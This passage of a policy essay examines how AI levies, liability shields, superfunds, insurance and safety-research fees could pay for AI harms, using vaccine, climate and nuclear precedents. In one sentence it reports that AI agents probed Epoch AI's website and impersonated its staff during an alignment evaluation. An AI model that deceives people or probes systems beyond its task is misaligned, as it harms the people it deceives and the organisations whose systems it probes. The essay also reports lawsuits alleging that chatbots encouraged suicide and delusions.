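*Sharing the Algorithm*, the article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz that inspired Sanders's bill, argues for a one-time tax that AI companies pay in new shares. Unlike an income tax, a share tax can raise money from companies with no profits, but so can a levy on revenue. The attractions of a share tax are that the company needs no cash to pay it and that the value of the public's stake grows with the business. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a recent class action against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company,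 which settled by giving the people it had harmed a 23 percent stake.

Shares are a risky reserve for a fund that pays for injuries. If an AI disaster led to many claims, the share prices of AI companies would probably fall just as the fund needed to sell. The vaccine fund avoids this by holding Treasury securities. LPE Project suggests that a public fund could sell some of its shares regularly. The fund could put the proceeds into safer assets, but each sale would reduce its voting power in the companies, which is one of the main reasons to own shares.

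Companies may also offer a milder alternative to a tax. After Sanders introduced the bill, President Trump and Sam Altman indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary way for the public to own AI shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, writing for LPE Project, warn that the shares might carry no voting rights and that a later administration could cancel the deal. Their warning is reasonable, since Britain's voluntary scheme for the gambling industry also let donors choose how much to give, and many gave too little.

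### Should business customers pay?

Irwin and colleagues would tax only the final use of AI and exempt sales from one business to another. Economists often prefer this approach because a tax on business purchases can build up along a supply chain. If a software company pays a 3 percent levy on tokens, then sells an AI service to an accountant and charges another 3 percent, the second levy is charged partly on the first. A company that did everything itself would pay only once, so the levy would favour large companies that don't need suppliers.

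In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also want to tax final AI services but not productive investment. Their underlying working paper (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows that a steady tax on consumption leaves the reward for saving unchanged, while a tax on the returns to capital reduces it. At 5 percent, $100 grows to about $265 in 20 years, but to only $219 if the government takes a fifth of each year's return.

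Their concern is how to pay for government as a whole if AI shrinks the share of income that goes to wages. The argument is weaker for a levy meant to help displaced workers, because the customers who replace staff with AI are mostly businesses. Exempting businesses would leave out the customers most closely connected to the harm. Faivre and Cen consider taxing companies' use of AI for this reason, though they note that it would also make AI more expensive for companies that use it to help their staff.

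### Who bears the cost?

How much of a levy a company can pass on to its customers depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. In a competitive market, the standard formula is:

customers' share = response of supply ÷ (response of supply + response of demand)

How a levy is split between companies and customers depends on how strongly each responds to price. If a 1 percent price rise would lead companies to supply 1 percent more and customers to buy 2 percent less, customers bear 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or a third, of the levy. A levy of $3 per unit then raises the price by $1 and leaves companies with $2 less per unit. If companies would instead supply 4 percent more, customers would bear two-thirds.

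Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Sellers can't expand quickly, so they would probably bear much of a new levy at first. Over several years, investors could build fewer data centres or put their money elsewhere, which would shift more of the cost to customers. These are predictions from theory. Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to model how a token tax would be passed on.

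Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that consumers would ultimately pay an AI tax and that it would be regressive, meaning it would take a larger share of income from poorer people. This burden matters more at high rates. If a company passed on the full levy, a 1 percent rate would add 20 cents to a $20 monthly subscription, while a 50 percent rate would add $10 and could price some people out.

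A levy in shares reduces the value of existing owners' holdings but does not add to the cost of each token, so the company has little reason to raise its prices. Bearer-Friend and Polcz conclude that shareholders would bear most of the levy. They also expect it to reduce investment somewhat, because new investors would get a smaller share of future profits.

### Rewarding careful companies

A flat AI levy, like the coal tax, would not reward care. Suppose two companies each have $1 billion in revenue, and one spends $20 million on extra safety testing. Under a 1 percent levy, both pay $10 million, so the careful company is $20 million worse off. If the government instead charged the careful company 0.5 percent and the other company 3 percent, they would pay $5 million and $30 million, and the careful company would be $5 million ahead even after paying for its tests.

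Fear of lawsuits can also encourage care, so a flat levy is most harmful when it comes with a liability shield. Vaccine makers have such a shield, but regulators also inspect and license their products. An AI levy that replaced lawsuits without similar regulation would remove one of the main reasons for AI companies to be careful.

Risk is hard to measure. Faivre and Cen suggest lower rates for companies whose systems do well on public tests of safety, fairness or privacy, but warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without becoming much safer. The FDIC can charge risky banks more because financial ratios help predict failure, but AI regulators have no comparable record of past disasters.

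Rankings of AI models by ability already depend on the method used. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. It also changed the statistical method behind that index. If a levy were based on a similar index of risk, a change of method could alter a company's bill even if its models stayed the same.

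The government could instead charge companies according to past claims, as many insurers do. This would suit common injuries, such as those from bad medical advice, but a company that had never caused a disaster would pay little however dangerous its next model was. It can also be unclear whom to charge. In October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during an alignment evaluation run by another organisation, Trajectory Labs. A regulator would have to decide whether such an incident counted against the model's developer or the organisation running the test.

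A simpler version would give discounts for precautions that inspectors can verify, such as outside testing before release or a working system for reporting injuries. The FDIC's proposed discount for banks that prepare for their own failure similarly rewards a useful action without requiring anyone to calculate the total risk.

Some harms may not be suitable for any such price. Faivre and Cen argue that a charge for violating privacy or discriminating against people would suggest that some of this conduct is acceptable. A levy could still compensate the victims, as long as the conduct remained illegal.

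### Getting around the levy

A company can avoid a levy on AI sales by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. In 2025 the best downloadable models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips to help find companies that do this. A registry would help find large installations but not models that run on ordinary hardware.

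The higher the rate, the more companies would switch. A business that spends $1 million a year on AI services would save $30,000 by avoiding a 3 percent levy, which is less than the cost of an engineer to run the replacement. One that spends $100 million would save $3 million and might find it worthwhile. The largest customers would therefore leave first, and the levy would lose a large part of its revenue.

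*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that downloadable models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they seem, because the leading models are also becoming much cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This suggests a small levy would not drive many customers away. But downloadable models are getting cheaper too, so the levy would still give customers one more reason to choose them.

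A levy on sales would reach foreign suppliers more easily than a levy on any other base. If it applies wherever the customer is, a Chinese company selling to an American business owes the same percentage as an American supplier. Many governments already collect consumption taxes on digital services from the sellers. A levy on training, electricity or shares would mostly spare developers based abroad and put their American competitors at a disadvantage.

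A sales levy still fails when the foreign model is free to download, as many Chinese ones are. If an American company rents computers to run such a model, the government could tax the rental. If the company owns the computers, there is no sale to tax.

The same problem arises when AI companies use their own models, because they don't invoice themselves. OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on purchases alone would encourage large companies to develop their own AI or build their own data centres.

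One solution is to estimate what in-house tokens would have sold for, as Casar's bill does. That works where the company sells similar tokens to others, but it is harder for a model used only in-house. Another is to charge for all data-centre use, including a company's own. Since in-house use has no price, Faivre and Cen think this would have to be a fixed fee per unit of computing, which the government would need to revise as chips improved. A percentage levy on sales, with a separate fee for very large private data centres, would cover most of the gap. Small companies running free models would escape the levy, but finding them all would probably cost more than they owed.

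## Which AI harms, and what safety work, could a fund pay for?

A levy could pay for injuries from AI errors that leave a dated record, such as a misread scan. Most of the harms in the current lawsuits against chatbot makers have too many possible causes for automatic payment. A fund could help governments recover from an AI-assisted cyberattack if investigators can establish what AI contributed. Displaced workers would be better off if they didn't have to prove that AI took their jobs. Safety research has no victims to compensate, so it needs a steady budget.

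| Purpose | Injury | Test of cause | Price | Payer of last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual injuries | A listed condition, death or financial loss | Company logs and medical records | Fixed or capped awards | Treasury, through repayable advances |
| Orphan costs | Damage that a government has to repair after an attack or accident | Investigators' finding that AI contributed | Cost of the repair | Treasury |
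| Lost jobs | A layoff or a long search for work | AI, or no test if all displaced workers qualify | Share of the old wage, plus training | General revenue |
| Safety work | None | None | Yearly budget | General revenue |

### Could a table of injuries cover chatbots?

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

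Parents have also sued chatbot developers, alleging that the companies knowingly included features that harm children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the main legal theories: the design was unreasonably dangerous, the company failed to warn users, it released the product without adequate safety checks, and it marketed the chatbot as safe while hiding the risks. Under a no-fault fund, families would not have to prove any of this, but they would still have to show that the chatbot caused the injury.

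The vaccine programme can presume cause because a vaccination has a date and its listed injuries appear within a known time. Suicide and psychosis have many causes, and someone may talk to a chatbot every day for a year before a crisis. A table of presumed chatbot injuries would therefore have to rely on statistics. Suppose heavy users develop a condition at R times the rate of otherwise similar people. Roughly, the share of their cases that the chatbot caused is:

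share caused = (R − 1) ÷ R

If chatbot users suffer a harm at 1.5 times the rate of similar people who don't use chatbots, the chatbot caused a third of the users' cases. A fund that paid all of them would pay two people the chatbot did not injure for every one it did. The ratio has to be above 2 before the chatbot is the more likely cause in a typical case. It is also hard to measure, because people who are already lonely or ill may use chatbots more.

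A loose table would also be expensive. If a condition strikes one person in 10,000 each year, about 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users will develop it annually even if the chatbot harms nobody. Paying each of them $250,000, the vaccine programme's payment for a death, would cost $2.5 billion a year. Autism claims pose the same risk to the vaccine fund.

Unlike with vaccines, the company's logs can show what happened with a chatbot. A narrow table could therefore list events instead of diagnoses. For example, the fund could presume that the chatbot caused a death if the user told it about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts, and the user died within days. That would cover some of the strongest cases, but the fund would need legal power to obtain the logs.

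Harms from medical AI are easier to fit into a table. Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* proposes a programme for injured patients modelled on the vaccine one. If software misses a tumour, the scan has a date and other radiologists can reread it. But doctors also miss tumours without software, and under this scheme their patients would still have to prove negligence, so two people with the same injury would have very different chances of payment.

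### Is a liability shield a fair price?

Sie argues that lawsuits are for people who have been wronged, so a patient who can't show that anyone breached a duty has no claim, however bad the injury. Sie also argues that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, stretches the law too far. A no-fault fund would pay the patient without discouraging companies from developing useful medical AI.

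*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme for injuries in regulatory sandboxes, which some governments run so that companies can test new technology under supervision and with temporary exemptions from the law. People hurt in tests that followed the rules often receive slow or inadequate compensation. The case for public money is stronger here than for ordinary products because the government agreed to the test.

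For AI in general, the vaccine bargain is a weak precedent. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains that Congress offered a liability shield because lawsuits were threatening the vaccine supply. AI companies are still releasing new models despite the suits against them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) also questions whether the public should underwrite private risk in fields that, unlike vaccination, don't clearly provide a public good.

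Industry groups want liability to depend on fault. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposes a state bill, HB5044, that would make chatbot providers liable even if they took all reasonable care, arguing that companies can't control everything users do with a chatbot. That is a fair objection to the bill, but it also weakens the case for a liability shield, because if only careless companies can lose in court, a shield mainly protects them.

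Shielding companies from lawsuits can also leave injured people with very little compensation. Covid-19 vaccine makers have this protection, but the programme that replaced lawsuits requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" and gives people one year to claim, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard.

A fairer design would let people quickly take a modest payment and keep the right to sue. A court would subtract the payment from any later award, and the fund could recover its money from a company at fault, as the black lung fund does from coal operators. Lawsuits also force companies to disclose documents, which matters because much of the information about how AI companies manage risk isn't public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

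A fund would be most useful when the company can't pay. Futurism reported that Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Investors had once valued it at over $1 billion, but the company said the winning bid for its platform in December was just over $32 million. Families with claims would probably have to share whatever is left with other creditors.

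### Frazier's AI Superfund

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes charging AI developers, and large corporations that adopt AI, for the public cost of the large-scale harm it causes. Frazier bases the idea on Vermont's climate law, which requires large fossil fuel producers to help pay for damage from climate change. Frazier argues that AI developers and adopters know the likely risks and could slow down, so they should share the cost if they go ahead.

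One of Frazier's examples is a rise in cyberattacks over five years. If investigators could trace a meaningful fraction of the attacks to advances in AI, AI developers would owe part of what governments spent on recovery. For instance, if recovery cost $2 billion and AI accounted for a quarter of the damage, the developers would owe $500 million. Frazier thinks dividing the bill among developers might be easier than people expect, because a handful of companies make the most advanced and popular models.

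Frazier answers the objection that the attacker is to blame by comparing AI developers to carmakers, who don't pay for accidents that drivers cause but do pay when a defect makes the car dangerous. By the same reasoning, a company that can't make a model resistant to serious misuse should not release it. The comparison works best where a developer skipped a known safeguard. It is weaker for a general coding tool, since the skill that helps an attacker find a flaw in software also helps its owner fix it.

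### How the climate laws divide the bill

Vermont and New York charge companies responsible for more than one billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions, regardless of fault. The Vermont General Assembly's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program* counts emissions from 1995 to 2024. Both states calculate a company's emissions from the fuel it extracted or refined, and use them to set its share of the cost.

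| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Total to recover | What the state treasurer estimates that the emissions cost Vermont | $75 billion |
| Company's share | Based on its share of emissions | Based on its emissions above one billion tons |
| Payment | 20% within six months, then 10% a year for eight years | At least 8% at the start, the rest over up to 24 years |

New York's formula, which Counsel Stack's *The climate change adaptation cost recovery program* reproduces, charges the largest producers more per ton. A company responsible for 21 billion tons is charged for 20 billion, while one responsible for 2 billion is charged for 1 billion. The larger company therefore pays 20 times as much for 10.5 times the emissions.

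In New York, the companies above the threshold must together cover the whole total, so they also pay for smaller producers' emissions. Vermont's law, as enacted in 2024, appears to measure each company's emissions against all fossil fuel emissions, which would leave the public to cover the smaller producers' share.

The earlier text published by the New York State Senate set a total of $75 billion in advance and gave each company a share of it. Vermont has to estimate its costs before it can bill any company, and the deadline for that estimate is now 15 January 2027, a year later than originally set, according to Counsel Stack's *Vermont Statutes* (2026).

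### The court challenges

On 31 August 2026 Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that federal law overrides New York's Climate Change Superfund Act. According to *Federal Court Holds New York Climate Change Superfund Act Preempted*, a summary by the law firm Hodgson Russ, she relied on a 2021 federal appeals court decision that stopped New York City from using state law to sue oil companies over worldwide emissions. She found "very little daylight" between such a lawsuit and the new charge. She also ruled that charging foreign producers would intrude on the federal government's power over foreign affairs.

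A second judge reached the same conclusions on 23 September in a case brought by the federal government, and the state appealed a month later, according to Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. New York*. The same appeals court precedent applies in Vermont. The judge there heard two challenges in March but had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*.

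The Supreme Court may settle the question for every state. On 5 October it heard *Suncor v. Boulder County*, on whether federal law blocks state-law claims over climate damage. The justices' questions left the outcome unclear (Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*), and a decision may not come until spring. Pat Parenteau, a Vermont law professor, warned that the worst outcome would leave states with "billions and billions of dollars piling up with no recourse" (Winters (2026), in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*). Seven lawmakers in five other states told Winters that the New York rulings had limited relevance to them, and most still wanted laws of their own.

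An AI Superfund might avoid some of these problems. The New York rulings depend heavily on the Clean Air Act, and Congress has passed no comparable law on damage from AI. But a state that charged developers for harm from AI use around the world could still face the foreign affairs argument. A federal fund would avoid conflict between state and federal law. Frazier also warns that companies could object to paying for conduct that was legal at the time, but an AI law could largely avoid that objection by covering only future harm.

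The larger problem is measuring each company's contribution. Officials can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel records, and a ton does the same damage whoever emits it, but cyberattacks have no comparable unit. Dividing the bill by number of users would charge the most to the companies with the most popular models. Attackers may prefer a downloadable model whose safeguards they can remove, so the company with the best safeguards could pay the most.

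Frazier admits that tracing attacks to AI is a "big assumption". A more workable version would charge developers when an investigation shows that their safeguards failed, and use a general levy only for costs that nobody can trace.

### Should lost jobs need a cause?

Frazier's Superfund would also charge companies that adopt AI for the unemployment they cause, on the assumption that economists can eventually identify the causes "with some precision". The evidence from 2026 is not that precise:

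- Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*
- In France, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment showed no clear fall, according to the Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*.
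- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

These findings may all be right, since they cover different countries and use different measures. But an official could not use even the American result to determine why a particular person is out of work.

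A programme that starts with layoffs might also miss much of the harm. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attribute the gap to people who were never hired and name AI as a possible cause. Trade Adjustment Assistance investigated why a group of workers had lost their jobs, an approach that would miss graduates whom no company hired because they were never laid off.

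Equitable Growth recommends that most help for workers displaced by AI should go to everyone who loses a job, with extra support for groups that face particular difficulties. It notes that it would be odd to give a highly paid worker displaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. It also suggests presuming that people in high-risk occupations qualify for any targeted help, and setting a deadline for approving it. The list of occupations would work like an injury table, though unions and employers would lobby over what it includes.

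The best argument for tying aid to a particular cause of job loss is that it may reduce political opposition. Work by Kim and Pelc on 25 years of trade petitions, cited by Equitable Growth, found that counties where more workers had won trade assistance were less likely to ask for protection from imports. Rejected petitions had no such effect. Visible help for people displaced by AI might similarly reduce demands to block the technology.

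Targeted aid is also cheaper. A levy that raised $1 billion a year could give $10,000 each to 100,000 workers, but only $500 each to 2 million. General revenue would have to pay for most of a universal programme, with an AI levy adding to it. Companies could still pay because AI contributes to the problem overall, and workers would not each have to prove a connection to AI.

### Paying for safety work

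Safety research, testing and inspection aim to prevent injuries, not compensate people for them, so they are not remediation. Nobody files claims for this work, so there are no unpaid bills to show when its budget is too small. Companies also have a reason to spend too little on research that benefits everyone, because they bear the whole cost and their competitors share the results.

Voluntary funding for this work has been modest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the companies and philanthropists. Britain's gambling levy provided more than twice that for research in its first year. Anthropic has since committed $200 million, but for economic research. The company is spending another $150 million on a fellowship for early-career professionals, according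 to Huamani.

A compulsory fee could raise far more than the Forum's initial fund. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annual revenue of about $100 billion, so a fee of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million a year, ten times the size of that fund. No American fee of this kind exists yet. New York will charge large developers, but the money will pay only for supervision.

The Federal Aviation Administration is a good precedent for paying for AI supervision with industry fees. It gets most of its budget from a trust fund financed by taxes on air tickets, cargo and fuel. Amodei wants AI rules as rigorous as the agency's, with tests and audits before release. But inspectors need a budget that follows their workload, and AI revenue could fall in a year when the models became more dangerous.

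Research money is harder to spend well. Companies might apply for grants to run tests they would otherwise have paid for themselves, so the levy would displace private money as the Superfund taxes displaced appropriations. Keeping developers off the grant panels would help, as would paying for work they have little reason to do, such as independent attempts to find faults in their models. Research and compensation should also have separate accounts, since a surge in injury claims could otherwise use up the research budget.

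### Would insurance do better?

For ordinary injuries, insurance has an advantage over a flat levy because an insurer can charge a careless company more. Insurers already sell cover for AI risks, and existing policies may pay for some claims, according to *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents. For example, a business's professional liability policy might cover bad advice from its AI system. Tran's 2026 paper adds that insurance can pay a victim before the model's developer and the company using it have settled who was at fault.

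Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for their mistakes. *Acting with AI* therefore recommends tying liability to precautions that others can verify, such as limits on what an agent may do. Insurance also doesn't help victims if the company didn't buy it. Governments could make insurance compulsory and add a small levy-funded guarantee scheme. Insurers would handle most claims, and the fund would pay when a company was uninsured or bankrupt. For common injuries, this seems better than sending every claim to a public fund.

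General taxation is a better way than an AI levy to pay for help with lost jobs, because the government can help every displaced worker without deciding which losses AI caused. Lawmakers also don't have to define an AI company. But Congress can cut the money when budgets are tight, so a permanent levy could still provide a minimum level of funding.

### Harm too large for any fund

None of these arrangements could pay for a catastrophe. A fund that collected $1 billion a year for ten years and earned 4 percent interest would hold about $12 billion, or 1.2 percent of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster.

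*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), model legislation from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It compares the most powerful models with abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Its shareholders lose nothing extra when the damage exceeds that amount, so liability deters too little.

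An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit suits against developers over "critical harms", including 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a company must not have acted intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety reports (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Anthropic did not side with OpenAI, which supports the bill. Elena Gurevich, an AI lawyer, wrote on LinkedIn that it replaces responsibility with "compliance rituals" (PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). The reported conditions include neither insurance nor payments into a fund, so victims or taxpayers would bear the loss.

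Nuclear power is a better model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American operators buy private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, all of them owe further payments up to a limit. Congress would have to decide how to cover anything beyond that. An AI version could keep a small fund for immediate help and charge the largest AI companies afterwards, much as the FDIC charged mainly the larger banks after the 2023 failures. But a disaster might destroy the companies' value, leaving little to collect. Tran describes the government as the reinsurer of last resort for risks of this size. If the public will have to pay for most of a catastrophe, it has good reason to insist on precautions before a dangerous model is released.
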